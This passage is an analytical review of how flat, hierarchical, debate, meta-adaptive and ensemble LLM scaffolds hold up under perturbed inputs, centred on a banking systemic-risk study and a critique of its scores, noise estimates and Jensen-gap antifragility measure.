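# Flat, hierarchical, debate, meta-adaptive and ensemble scaffolds: how well they keep language-model reasoning stable when inputs are perturbed

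## What the five scaffolds are and how robustness is measured

A large language model continues a text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time. One round of this, from prompt to finished text, is a model call. Many systems make more than one call per question. They split the question up, ask it several times, or use one call to criticise the output of another. A scaffold is the ordinary program code that decides when each call happens, what text goes into it and how the outputs are combined into a single answer. The model it calls is the backbone model. A call with a standing role ("you are the credit-risk specialist") is usually called an agent.

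Developers build scaffolds mainly to improve accuracy on hard tasks. They often also hope that several model calls will be steadier than one when the input is misspelt, reworded, overloaded, contradictory or false. It isn't obvious that they will be, because each extra call can introduce a misreading as well as catch one.

Randomness makes robustness harder to measure, because the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs. At every step the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually draws from that distribution instead of always taking the most likely token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Results still vary at temperature 0, which should in theory remove the randomness. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) reports a standard deviation above 1.5 percentage points between supposedly identical runs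 at temperature 0, and attributes it to the computing infrastructure. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, the same model attempted the same 980 tasks twice at temperature 0, and 113 of them (11.5%) changed between pass and fail.

### One misspelt problem, five procedures

A perturbed input might be a short word problem with two letters swapped: "A baker fills 6 trasy with 8 rolls each and sells 30 rolls. How many rolls are left?" The answer is still 18, and a human reader barely notices the typo.

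In a flat scaffold, a single model call receives the text as typed, works out 48 − 30, and returns the final answer. If the odd word throws the model off, no later step corrects the error. The argument for flat scaffolds is that they have no hand-offs, so no summary can lose the 30 and no coordinator can garble the question before another call answers it.

In a hierarchical scaffold, a coordinator call reads the whole problem and writes subtasks. For example, one specialist call receives only "6 trays hold 8 rolls each; how many rolls is that?" and returns 48. Another receives "48 rolls, 30 sold; how many remain?" and returns 18. The coordinator then reads both results alongside the original problem, checks that they fit together and writes the answer. Supporters argue that narrower subtasks contain less that could confuse each specialist, and that the coordinator can see all the specialists'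 work.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) states the second of these points as a small theorem. Suppose *n* workers each handle one subtask and each errs with probability *p*. If the last step only pastes the results together, any single error makes the final answer wrong, so the whole system can fail up to *n* times as often as one worker. If a central hub detects each error with probability *d*, only a share 1 − *d* gets past it, and the upper limit falls to *n*(1 − *d*) times one worker's error rate. With four subtasks and a hub that detects 80% of errors, the limit is 0.8 times that rate, slightly better than a single worker.

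The coordinator detects errors by noticing inconsistencies, so it can miss its own misreadings. If it misread "trasy" before writing the subtasks, the specialists' results will agree with each other and with the misreading. A coordinator that restates the problem is also repairing it, which is risky. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had the small model Llama-3.1-8B clean up misspelt prompts before answering, on 100 examples per condition. With keyboard typos in the school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark, this recovered half of the lost accuracy. On BoolQ, a test of yes/no questions about a passage, accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.13 because the rewriting changed passage content that the questions depended on.

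A debate scaffold gives the misspelt problem to two or more calls. Suppose one answers 18 and the other leaves out the sale and answers 48. In the next round, each call receives the other's solution and criticises it. A judge call, a vote or eventual agreement then settles the answer. Some designs assign the sides in advance, such as an optimist and a pessimist. Mutual criticism is meant to keep the answer stable, because one call may point out the missing subtraction in the other's solution. This requires at least one call to be correct or to flag a possible error, and a correct call to keep its answer when criticised.

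An ensemble scaffold also sends the same text to several calls, but no call receives another's output. Five calls might return 18, 18, 48, 18 and 14, and a vote picks 18. Other ensembles end with a call that reads all the answers and writes a synthesis. Voting helps because random errors scatter over different wrong answers while correct solutions agree, so a majority does better than a single call as long as the calls are right more often than not and err independently. If "trasy" causes the same misreading in most of the calls, the vote will pick the resulting wrong answer.

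Running several calls in parallel does not by itself make an error-correcting ensemble. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) tests an "independent" multi-agent design whose last step joins the outputs end to end without comparing them or taking a vote. This omission is deliberate and isolates the effect of parallel work.

A meta-adaptive scaffold has a controller that chooses the procedure after examining the problem or the first results. For the baker problem, it might start with a single call, detect that the reasoning skips a sentence, and only then order a debate or a stricter check. This avoids the risks of hand-offs on easy inputs and adds structure only where there are signs of trouble. However, the controller has to detect trouble from the same perturbed text, or from answers that other calls derived from it.

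These mechanisms are proposals, and guidance on choosing between designs is usually qualitative. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, rates the fault tolerance of ensembles as high, of hierarchies as medium and of a single supervisor with workers as low, and recommends ensembles for high-stakes decisions where reliability matters more than efficiency. The scaffolds also differ in how many model calls they make. In *When Stress Becomes Signal*, the one study that runs all five families on the same prompts, de la Chica, Vera and Rodríguez (2026) expect one call for the flat scaffold, three for debate, four for the ensemble, at least four for the meta-adaptive scaffold and five for the hierarchy. A scaffold may therefore do better simply because it uses more calls. A matched-budget comparison, which allows each scaffold the same number of calls or tokens, removes that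 explanation.

### Perturbations that keep the meaning, and perturbations that don't

An input perturbation is a controlled change to the input, made to test whether the output changes or gets worse. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a robustness benchmark from Meta, defines a meaning-preserving perturbation as one that keeps the expected answer the same and removes no information the question needs. Typos, extra spaces and rewording normally qualify. *perturber* (2026), a software service that generates such changes, also offers simplification, translation into another language and back, restatement through double negatives, and reordering of the premises.

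"Trasy" passes the test, but a typo that changes the 8 to a 9 does not. The problem is still well formed, but its correct answer is now 24, and no trace of the original number remains for voting or debate to recover. Zhu and colleagues looked at GSM8K problems that models had solved in clean form and then received with swapped characters. When a swap affected a numeral, 77% of the answers became wrong, compared with 33% otherwise. Some of what looks like brittleness in such tests is therefore lost information, which limits what any scaffold can recover.

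Other perturbations deliberately change the information by introducing a contradiction, a stale figure or a false passage. If the sentence "The till shows 20 rolls sold" is added to the baker's problem, 18 is no longer clearly the best response. A good answer would mention the conflict or give a reason for trusting one number over the other. The answer should change if the new sentence corrects an old count, but not if a supplied passage is false and the model has grounds to know it. A scaffold that never changed its answer would look excellent on typos but could be badly wrong here, so results from the two kinds of test shouldn't be averaged together.

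### Gap, relative drop and noise

The robustness gap is performance on clean inputs minus performance on perturbed inputs. The relative drop is that gap divided by clean performance. Both are easy to misread, as some invented numbers show:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Gap | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat call | 80% | 70% | 10 points | 12.5% |
| Scaffold A | 88% | 78% | 10 points | 11.4% |
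| Scaffold B | 72% | 66% | 6 points | 8.3% |

Scaffold A gets more questions right than the flat call under both conditions, so most users would prefer it. However, typos still lower its accuracy by 10 points, the same loss as for the flat call. Its relative drop is smaller only because that loss is divided by a higher clean accuracy. Scaffold B has the smallest gap but the lowest accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs. A claim that a scaffold "improves robustness" could refer to the third column of numbers or only to the second, so it is worth checking which.

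Average accuracy can also hide instability. If one model answers half of the questions correctly in every wording and the other half wrongly in every wording, and a second model answers every question correctly in half of its wordings, both score 50%, but only the second is brittle. Romanou and colleagues distinguish such cases by splitting the total variance of correctness into the variance between questions, which reflects difficulty, and the average variance within a question across its wordings. Their brittleness score is the within-question share of the total, so the first model would score 0 and the second 1. Because they ran each prompt once, the within-question part also includes sampling noise, so they treat it as an upper bound on the effect of wording.

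Run-to-run variance, the spread of scores between repeated runs of the same system on the same inputs, is a bigger problem for gaps than for plain scores. Comparing the gaps of two scaffolds involves four scores. If these vary independently, each with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the difference between the gaps has a standard deviation of √4 × 1.5 = 3 points. A gap that is 3 points smaller in a single run may therefore be due to chance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which repeated each evaluation ten times, gives the same warning about gains of 2 or 3 points in plain scores.

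The remedy is more runs, but detecting small differences takes many. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues (2026) that, for coding agents, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs and a 1-point gain about 36. Comparing two gaps instead of two scores doubles the variance, so it would need roughly twice as many runs. Scores also vary more on short benchmarks. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes an Arabic-centred model, reports running every benchmark three times. Almost 90% of results varied by less than 1 point, but the standard deviation averaged 3.1 on a benchmark of 100 questions.

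### How brittle a single model is

Backbone models are not robust to perturbations on their own, which leaves scaffolds something to fix. How fragile the models appear depends heavily on what the experimenters change and how they score the results.

de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, gave 19 multi-step science problems to seven open-weight models under eight transformations: the problem unchanged, paraphrased, with its facts reordered, expanded, contracted, set in an academic frame, set in a business frame, and with a contrasting scenario added. The most stable model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, gave what they call invariant responses in 79.6% of cases. The least stable, gpt-oss-20b, managed 27.0%.

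"Invariant" has a weak meaning here. A program turned each solution and the reference solution into vectors and measured their similarity, and a response counted as invariant if that similarity changed by less than 0.05. A solution that ends in 17 instead of 18 could easily pass. The most stable model was far from the best on average similarity to the reference, scoring 0.514 against 0.667 for Hermes-4-70B. Each prompt had one run at temperature 0.7, so some of the instability is sampling noise, and a cap of 1,024 tokens may have cut off models that reason at length. The percentages match a count over all 152 pairs of problem and transformation (79.6% is 121 of them). That would include the unchanged problems and the contrasting scenarios, which de Zarzà and colleagues describe as a control that doesn't strictly preserve meaning.

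The paper concludes that larger models are less stable than smaller ones of the same family. Its results support this for Qwen3 but not for gpt-oss, where the larger model is more stable on all three reported measures. The Hermes results are mixed. It seems safer to conclude that size doesn't predict stability in this small sample.

*Brittlebench* scores correctness instead of similarity, on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Its main figures are for the most damaging perturbation of each kind. The worst word-level change, such as adding typos or splitting words, lowers the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, with its reasoning set to minimal, by 9.3. The open-weight models lose between 7.1 and 9.4 points, so the commercial models have no clear advantage on these changes. Paraphrasing lowers most models' scores much less (0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5), though GPT-5 loses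 5.7. Differences in wording account for about half of the variance in correctness for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones.

Newer models appear in a September 2026 study of scientific agents. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, turned 620 science problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent turns and ran eight models on them, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model worked alone, in the same agent pipeline, three times per condition. Average losses in accuracy ran from about 5 points to well over 50:

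| What the perturbation does | Average loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Replaces scientific terms | 5.2 |
| Changes units or scales | 5.5 |
| Changes variables or symbols | 5.6 |
| Adds a source that conflicts with another | 5.7 |
| Removes a needed condition | 21.5 |
| Introduces a false premise | 25.6 |
| Alters data or statistics | 44.5 |
| Cites unsupported expert authority | 53.4 |

The agents held up reasonably well under the perturbations in the first three rows, which are fairly close to meaning-preserving changes. Claude Opus 5 lost only 0.7 points when the terminology changed. The heavy losses came from changed information, especially altered data. Open conflicts between sources did little harm, presumably because the agent can notice them. With altered data, the agents mostly kept moving the task forward, and the share of turns that did so fell by just 2.1 points. When the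 effect of a perturbation spread beyond the turn where it first appeared, it was still present at the end in 82.9% of cases.

It is hard to say how much of this is poor reasoning, because Lyu and colleagues always mark against the answer to the original problem. An agent that calculates flawlessly from altered data therefore fails. In one of their published examples, the perturbed turn contains a wrong intermediate value, twice the one the agent has just derived, and an instruction to use it in the next step. The agent complies and is marked as failing the task. An ideal assistant would have objected, so the test does measure a worthwhile ability, but one closer to vigilance than to stability under noise.

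### Longer reasoning inside one call

An alternative to adding more calls is to let a single call reason for longer. In chain-of-thought reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which gives even a flat scaffold some ability to recover from a bad start. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to derive the extent of this ability in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*.

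They treat reasoning as a repeated update. The model's internal state after step *k* depends on the state before it and on the input: hₖ = f(hₖ₋₁, x). Let δ be the perturbation of the input, and εₖ the resulting shift in the state after step *k*. The main assumption is that *f* can't magnify differences without limit. A difference in the previous state passes through multiplied by at most γ, which is below 1, and a difference in the input by at most C. This gives

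‖εₖ‖ ≤ γ‖εₖ₋₁‖ + C‖δ‖.

Each step shrinks the disturbance inherited from the previous step but adds a new one, because the model reads the perturbed input again every time. Applying the inequality over many steps gives a bound that converges to C‖δ‖/(1 − γ). If the final answer can tolerate a shift of size R, stability is guaranteed only for perturbations no larger than R(1 − γ)/C, however long the chain gets. The guarantee therefore never covers perturbations of every size. Wang and colleagues go further and conclude that even infinitely long reasoning can't eliminate the effect of a perturbation, which the bound can't prove because it is only an upper bound.

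They also claim that the theorem shows longer chains to be more robust, but this doesn't follow from their definitions. The bound would have to fall as steps accumulate, which requires the first step to be disturbed by more than the eventual limit. Both chains start from the same blank state, however, so the first shift is at most C‖δ‖. This is below the limit of C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), and the bound loosens toward that limit as the chain gets longer. With C = 1 and γ = 0.5, a perturbation of size 1 can shift the first step by at most 1, the second by 1.5 and the third by 1.75, approaching 2.

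So the case for longer reasoning rests on their experiments, which varied only the instructions and left the questions intact. Four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters answered each question under many different instruction prompts. Disagreement among the answers generally fell as the number of reasoning steps rose, then levelled off within the 16 steps requested.

Step-by-step reasoning seems to give little protection when the question itself is damaged. Zhu and colleagues misspelt 10% of the words in four benchmarks and ran GPT-5.4 with its thinking mode off and on. Accuracy on the clean questions was practically the same, at 90.8% with thinking off and 90.5% with it on. Keyboard typos lowered accuracy by 9.3 points without thinking and 14.7 with it. In *Brittlebench*, step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 more accurate under typos, deleted words and stray spaces, fixing 2.4 times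 as many answers as it spoiled. But the average loss from the perturbations fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38.

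## Five scaffolds on the same stressed banking prompts

The study that runs all five families on the same prompts was designed to evaluate antifragility, the ability to gain from stress. In May 2026, de la Chica and colleagues at Santander AI Lab introduced its framework, CAFE (Cognitive Antifragility Framework for Evaluation). The study's main statistic, the Jensen gap, measures how widely the effects of stress spread. Computing it required scores for every scaffold on clean and stressed versions of the same prompts, and those scores also allow a robustness comparison. The single call scores highest under stress, but by a small margin and according to one automatic judge.

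### The task and the four stressors

Each prompt asks for an assessment of the systemic risk around a financial institution, and there is no answer key. One example is Banco Norte, a Spanish retail bank. Its CET1 ratio (core capital as a share of risk-weighted assets) is 10.8%. Its liquidity coverage ratio, which compares liquid assets with the cash the bank could lose in a month of stress, is 104%, and 1.8% of its loans are non-performing. The prompt also gives figures for trading risk, operational losses and short-term funding, and mentions volatile interest rates. The response must cover capital, liquidity, credit quality, market risk, operational resilience and interconnectedness, and end with a clear risk rating and specific recommendations.

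De la Chica and colleagues generated 50 clean prompts of this kind and ten stressed variants of each, 500 variants in all. Every variant mixes four stressors, each with an intensity between 0 and 1. They drew the intensities independently from normal distributions and set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

| Stressor | What it puts into the prompt | Mean intensity | Standard deviation |
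|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | Contradictory claims about the bank's risk | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Load | Extra caveats, ratios, dependencies and supervisory notes | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| Ambiguity | Unclear entities, metrics and references | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Drift | Stale or mismatched reporting periods | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The first variant of the Banco Norte prompt has a conflict intensity of 0.298 and a load intensity of 0.661. It includes an internal note that describes capital as both comfortably above target and below the recovery trigger, the level that sets off a bank's recovery plan. It also includes unaudited ratios, remarks about settlement lags, and a mix of documents from the fourth quarter of 2025 and the second quarter of 2024. Another variant replaces concrete references with phrases such as "that buffer" and adds nine-month-old exposure data.

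All the stressors except the extra caveats change the prompt's meaning, so the best answer to a stressed prompt may well differ from the best answer to the clean one. Each stressed prompt also combines all four stressors, so we can't tell from the average scores which of them lowered performance.

### How the study builds each scaffold

In the flat scaffold, one agent writes the whole assessment. The hierarchical scaffold uses specialists in credit, market, liquidity and operational risk, then synthesizes their work. In the debate scaffold, a risk optimist (the "bull") argues with a risk pessimist (the "bear"), and an arbitrator settles the debate. The ensemble scaffold runs three independent analysts and passes their work to a consensus builder. The meta-adaptive scaffold starts with the debate and adds a controller that can request a stricter synthesis when coherence falls or drift increases.

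All five scaffolds get the same general instructions to keep to banking terminology, reason over the stressed input as given, and deal explicitly with contradiction, overload, ambiguity and drift. The flat call's prompt therefore already names the kinds of problems to look for. A multi-call design might have a larger advantage over a single call without that warning, but the study didn't test this.

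The details of the other scaffolds matter too. Banco Norte's hierarchy has no specialist for capital adequacy or interconnectedness, two of the six areas in the prompt, and the contradiction in the first stressed variant is about capital. Any specialist could mention the contradiction, but the synthesis call presumably has to resolve it. In the debate, the optimist and the pessimist can each find a sentence in the same note that supports their side, and the prompt gives the arbitrator little basis for deciding which is true.

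The ensemble's last call uses the three analysts' long reports to write a fourth, since there is no sensible way to count votes between them. The usual case for majority voting therefore doesn't carry over directly. All three analysts also read the same contradictory note.

The paper doesn't name the backbone model or the judge model, so it is hard to tell whether its results apply to weak models, strong models, or both.

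### The scores

The judge sees only the prompt and the finished response. It scores the response from 0 to 1 on each of four criteria: coherence, novel inference (new conclusions supported by the prompt), contradiction resolution, and structural preservation (higher scores mean less structural drift). It deducts points for unsupported claims, for ignoring contradictions, overload or stale dates, and for overconfidence about ambiguous material. The quality score is the average of the four scores.

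| Scaffold | Expected calls | Clean quality | Stressed quality | Drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0.831 | 0.566 | 0.265 | 31.8% |
| Hierarchical | 5 | 0.814 | 0.547 | 0.267 | 32.8% |
| Debate | 3 | 0.834 | 0.553 | 0.281 | 33.7% |
| Meta-adaptive | 4 or more | 0.821 | 0.553 | 0.267 | 32.6% |
| Ensemble | 4 | 0.840 | 0.543 | 0.297 | 35.4% |

Every scaffold loses about a third of its score when the prompts are stressed. That drop is roughly ten times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds, which is 0.026 on clean prompts and 0.024 on stressed ones.

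The ensemble ranks first on clean prompts but last on stressed ones, while the flat call rises from third to first. The hierarchy scores 0.017 below the flat call on clean prompts and 0.019 below it on stressed ones, so it looks slightly worse on both and almost equally sensitive to stress. Only the ensemble and, to a lesser extent, the debate score higher than the flat call on clean prompts and lower on stressed ones.

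The meta-adaptive scaffold, which adds a controller to the debate, has a relative drop one percentage point smaller than the debate's. Nearly all of that difference comes from a lower score on clean prompts, so it is little evidence that the controller improves stability. On stressed prompts the two score almost the same, 0.5532 for meta-adaptive and 0.5527 for debate.

### Could the differences be noise?

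The paper gives confidence intervals for its Jensen gap but not for the quality scores. Each scaffold has only one scored response per prompt, so run-to-run variance cannot be estimated directly. The meta-adaptive scaffold has no scored response for two of the 500 stressed prompts.

A rough estimate is still possible. For another part of the analysis, de la Chica and colleagues fit a model that predicts the judge's scores from the stress intensities. Its typical error, averaged over the four scores, is 0.104 for the flat scaffold and 0.129 for the ensemble. Suppose these are the standard deviations of the noise in a single quality score. That is probably too pessimistic, because errors in the four scores partly cancel when the judge's scores are averaged. With 500 independent stressed prompts, the standard error of the difference between the two scaffolds would be

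√(0.104² + 0.129²) / √500 ≈ 0.0074.

The observed difference of 0.024 would then be 3.2 standard errors, but the 500 prompts aren't independent. Each clean prompt has ten variants with the same bank and mostly the same figures, so a scaffold that handles one variant badly may handle the other nine badly too.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports results for MGSM, a mathematics benchmark whose questions also come in groups of ten, because each of its 250 problems appears in ten languages. Accounting for this grouping raised the standard error of a model's score from 0.86 to 1.62 percentage points, a factor of 1.88. If the same factor held for the banking prompts, the standard error would be 0.014 and the flat scaffold would lead the ensemble by 1.7 standard errors. In the extreme case where ten variants carry no more information than one, the lead would shrink to one standard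 error.

The true factor for comparing two scaffolds is probably below 1.88, because a bank that is hard to assess should lower both scaffolds' scores, and subtracting one score from the other removes that shared variation.

Picking the best and worst of five scaffolds after seeing the scores can also make a chance difference look significant. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and compared all six pairs at the usual 5% level. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations. Five scaffolds make ten pairs, so under the Bonferroni correction (dividing the 5% by the number of comparisons), a difference must be about 2.8 standard errors to count as significant.

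So the ensemble may really do worse under stress, but the published numbers don't establish it. The flat scaffold's lead of 0.013 over the meta-adaptive one is weaker evidence of a real difference, and the 0.0005 gap between meta-adaptive and debate is no evidence at all. The ranking on clean prompts is even less reliable, because it rests on only 50 responses per scaffold. The ensemble leads debate there by 0.006, and that lead would disappear if a single ensemble response had scored 0.3 lower.

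The study's data could narrow this down without new model calls. One could subtract the ensemble's score from the flat scaffold's on every stressed prompt, average the ten differences for each clean prompt, and calculate the uncertainty from those 50 averages. Resampling whole groups of variants would serve much the same purpose. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses that approach for paraphrases of a single question.

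### A harder exam as well as a harder prompt

Suppose a scaffold answered the stressed Banco Norte prompt with the same report it gave for the clean prompt. The report would be just as coherent, but the judge would now take marks off because it ignored the planted contradiction about capital and the stale dates, neither of which was in the clean prompt.

The penalty is reasonable, since a bank supervisor would want to know about conflicting capital figures. But it also raises the marking standard, so the drop of one third doesn't show how much worse the responses became, if they did at all. On a mathematics benchmark with typos, the standard stays the same, so a lower score means more wrong answers. The paper reports only the average of the four scores for each condition, so readers can't tell whether the fall comes mainly from contradiction resolution, where one would expect the stricter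 standard to lower scores, or from coherence as well.

To help separate these effects, experts could write careful answers to some of the stressed prompts as a control and have the same judge score them. If those answers scored about 0.83, most of the drop would reflect the scaffolds' performance. If they scored 0.60, most of it would come from the rubric or from limits in the prompts.

The flat scaffold's "one third" drop depends partly on how strict the judge is. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), Sunkavalli had twelve language models mark the same 977 Portuguese essays on a scale from 0 to 1000. Their average severity differed by as much as 219 points, although their correlations with human marks were similar. If a stricter judge took 0.1 off every score in the banking study, the flat scaffold's absolute drop would stay at 0.265, but its relative drop would rise from 31.8% to 36.2%.

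Sunkavalli also found that sub-scores from a single call all reflect a general impression of the essay, and that using a separate call for each dimension halved this effect. If the CAFE judge produces its four scores together, their average may provide much less information than four separate checks would.

Because the same judge marks every scaffold, its general severity affects the ranking less than a preference for one kind of answer. A judge biased against long syntheses, for example, could mark the ensemble down on all 500 stressed prompts, and adding another 5,000 would only make the biased result look more precise. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, found that with three judges and 141 safety responses, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average, and disagreement between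 judges over particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. These figures are for an average safety score, so they don't show how much the banking ranking would change under another judge, but they suggest that a second judge would be more valuable than more prompts.

Cautious wording could be one such source of bias. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that most of the judge models it tested were biased against expressions of uncertainty, even when these didn't affect whether the answer was correct. Responses in the banking study become more cautious under stress. For example, the meta-adaptive scaffold's response to the stressed Banco Norte prompt describes the bank's true risk profile as uncertain. But the CAFE rubric penalises overconfidence about ambiguous material, which favours cautious wording, and it's unclear which effect is stronger.

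De la Chica and colleagues describe their judge as deterministic, which would remove one source of noise, but language-model judges can vary even at temperature 0. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites a test by Ayyagari (2026) in which four judges each ran ten times at that setting and between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls. Such small changes should largely average out over 500 prompts, but a consistent bias would remain even if the judge were perfectly deterministic. De la Chica and colleagues acknowledge that the rubric may be biased and suggest human calibration or several judges.

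### A stable score and a stable answer

The quality score does not measure whether a scaffold keeps its conclusion. In the published Banco Norte excerpts, the flat scaffold moves from a "Moderate" rating to "Moderate-to-High", and the debate scaffold moves from "Moderate" with a negative outlook to "Moderate-High". The hierarchical and ensemble scaffolds both move from "Moderate-High" to "High". The meta-adaptive scaffold moves from "Moderate / Amber" to heightened monitoring.

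All five scaffolds become more pessimistic, and the two that divide the work among the most analysts are the most pessimistic on both versions. One bank isn't nearly enough to establish a pattern. It's also unclear whether changing the rating was a mistake. If capital really has fallen below the recovery trigger, a worse rating is correct, and if nobody knows whether it has, more caution is at least defensible. The study measures how well one judge thinks the scaffolds handle bad information. A direct test of stability would have needed a fixed rating scale and some prompts with a known correct change.

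### What the extra calls bought

The flat scaffold used fewer calls than the scaffolds it outperformed, so extra computation can't explain its lead under stress. The other scaffolds' extra calls gave no visible protection on this task. The main evidence for the stronger claim that structure makes a system fragile is the ensemble's deficit, which is uncertain. The study also doesn't test how the flat scaffold would perform with an equal number of calls, for instance if it used three more to check and revise its own report.

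The study covers only banking risk, and the task may suit a single model call unusually well. The figures fit into one short prompt, and a good assessment has to relate them to each other. For example, thin liquidity matters more when a bank depends on short-term funding. Splitting the figures among specialists can lose some of these relationships.

More elaborate scaffolds have improved accuracy on another financial task. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent LLM Architectures for Financial Document Processing* (2026) compares four designs on 10,000 documents, scoring accuracy on individual fields and whole documents. With the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a hierarchy cost $0.261 per document, against $0.187 for a sequential pipeline, and offered the best trade-off between cost and accuracy. The most accurate design, which the study calls reflexive, cost $0.430 and got 75.8% of documents entirely right,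 while the sequential pipeline did not exceed 64.8% with any of the five models tested. The study did not measure losses under added stress, and its baseline was a pipeline instead of a single call. Its gains are compatible with the banking results, because a scaffold can raise accuracy on ordinary documents without reducing the loss when the information gets worse.

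## How the banking study measures the spread of stress effects

Quality fell by about a third in every scaffold, yet de la Chica and colleagues conclude that all five respond to stress in an "antifragility-compatible" way. They base this conclusion on the Jensen gap, a statistic that is positive for every scaffold and largest for the ensemble, whose quality dropped the most.

### Gaining from variability

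Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, call a system fragile if it suffers from variability in its environment and antifragile if it benefits. Their example of fragility is a coffee cup, which survives any number of small knocks but not one hard one. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, turn the idea into a simple comparison. Let f(x) be the response to a dose x, and compare two equal doses with a larger and a smaller dose that have the same average:

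F = [f(x + λ) + f(x − λ)]/2 − f(x).

If f measures something desirable, a positive F means that uneven doses do better than even ones.

A scaffold can pass this test even if its quality falls with stress. In an invented example, a scaffold scores 0.83 with no stress, 0.62 at a stress of 0.3 and 0.55 at 0.6. An even mix of clean and heavily stressed prompts would average 0.69, higher than the 0.62 from moderately stressed prompts alone. De la Chica and colleagues are therefore right that a drop in quality doesn't settle whether a system is antifragile. Some definitions are stricter. Taleb and Douady also require that the system not be fragile to large losses, and *Position* (2025), which argues for antifragility as a goal of AI safety, uses the word for systems that improve through exposure to stressors.

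De la Chica and colleagues measure the spread of what they call observed stress, which they infer from the judge's scores. They don't compute F for quality.

### From stress levels to scores and back

The banking study first models how stress affects scores by fitting a separate polynomial for each scaffold and each of the four judge scores. The variables are the designed intensities of conflict, load, ambiguity and drift. Each polynomial has 17 coefficients: a constant, four linear terms, four squares, six products of two stressors, and two cubic terms, one letting conflict alter the effect of load and the other letting ambiguity alter the effect of drift. Each fit uses all the scored responses for a scaffold, normally 50 clean and 500 stressed. The polynomials explain 67% to 72% of the variance in structural preservation, but only 24% to 35% of the variance in contradiction resolution.

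The next step runs this model backwards. Suppose a prompt has a designed conflict intensity of 0.30, and the response gets a lower score for contradiction resolution than the polynomial predicts at that level. A computer search looks for nearby intensities at which the predicted scores would be closer to the actual ones, and might settle on a conflict intensity of 0.45. The result of the search is the observed stress for that response. If xₙ is the designed stress for response *n*, sₙ its four scores and S(x) the polynomials' prediction, the search minimises

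‖sₙ − S(x)‖² + λ‖x − xₙ‖², with λ = 0.05.

The first part measures the mismatch between actual and predicted scores. The second penalizes moving away from the designed stress, because several combinations of intensities may explain the scores about equally well. The search also keeps every intensity between 0 and 1.

The last step compares two spreads. By Jensen's inequality, if φ is a convex (bowl-shaped) function, the average of φ(X) is at least as large as φ of the average. De la Chica and colleagues take φ to be the squared length of the stress vector, which turns the difference between the two into the total variance, the sum of the variances of the four stressors. The Jensen gap is then

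gap = total variance of observed stress − total variance of designed stress.

They label a scaffold antifragility-compatible if its gap is above 0.01, fragile if it is below −0.01, and resilient in between.

| Scaffold | Jensen gap | 95% interval | Stressor with the largest added spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.078 | 0.065 to 0.093 | Conflict |
| Flat | 0.079 | 0.066 to 0.094 | Ambiguity |
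| Meta-adaptive | 0.081 | 0.067 to 0.096 | Drift |
| Hierarchical | 0.087 | 0.072 to 0.101 | Ambiguity |
| Ensemble | 0.098 | 0.082 to 0.115 | Ambiguity |

The designed variance is about 0.186, so observed stress varies 42% to 52% more than designed stress. The intervals for all five scaffolds overlap. The largest difference, between ensemble and debate, is about 1.8 standard errors if the two estimates are independent, well below the roughly 2.8 needed for significance when comparing ten pairs.

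De la Chica and colleagues connect the last column to the scaffolds' designs. Debate is meant to bring out disagreement, and the meta-adaptive controller monitors drift. But the differences behind these labels are small, and the paper gives no intervals for them. Debate raises the standard deviation of conflict by 0.060, compared with 0.057 for the hierarchy and 0.056 for the ensemble. The meta-adaptive scaffold raises the standard deviation of drift by 0.058, compared with 0.054 for debate. Debate differs more from the other scaffolds on ambiguity, where it raises the standard deviation by only 0.028 and they raise it by between 0.050 and 0.061.

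### What the paper claims for the gap

De la Chica and colleagues state that no scaffold improved under stress and that a positive gap doesn't prove success at the task. They think a learning mechanism could use the extra spread, but nobody has built one yet. For example, a router could learn to send prompts with high observed conflict to a debate and prompts with high observed drift to a check of the dates.

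They also consider observed stress, which is inferred from four scores, too imprecise to use for individual responses. They add that the gap might shrink after successful learning, because the system would absorb stress more smoothly, or might stay positive while quality improves. A change in the gap alone therefore couldn't show whether the learning had worked.

Even this narrow claim assumes that the extra spread reflects structure in how a scaffold handles stress. De la Chica and colleagues don't test that assumption, but their equations and tables provide enough information for this report to check it with its own calculations below.

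### How unexplained scores widen the spread

The residual, rₙ = sₙ − S(xₙ), is the difference between a response's actual scores and the polynomials' prediction. If every residual were zero, observed stress would equal designed stress, so the gap between them would be zero and there would be no penalty.

Even a scaffold whose scores collapsed under stress would have a gap of zero and count as resilient if those scores followed the polynomials exactly. A gap can come only from the part of the scores that the polynomials fail to explain, where one would not normally expect to find structured variation.

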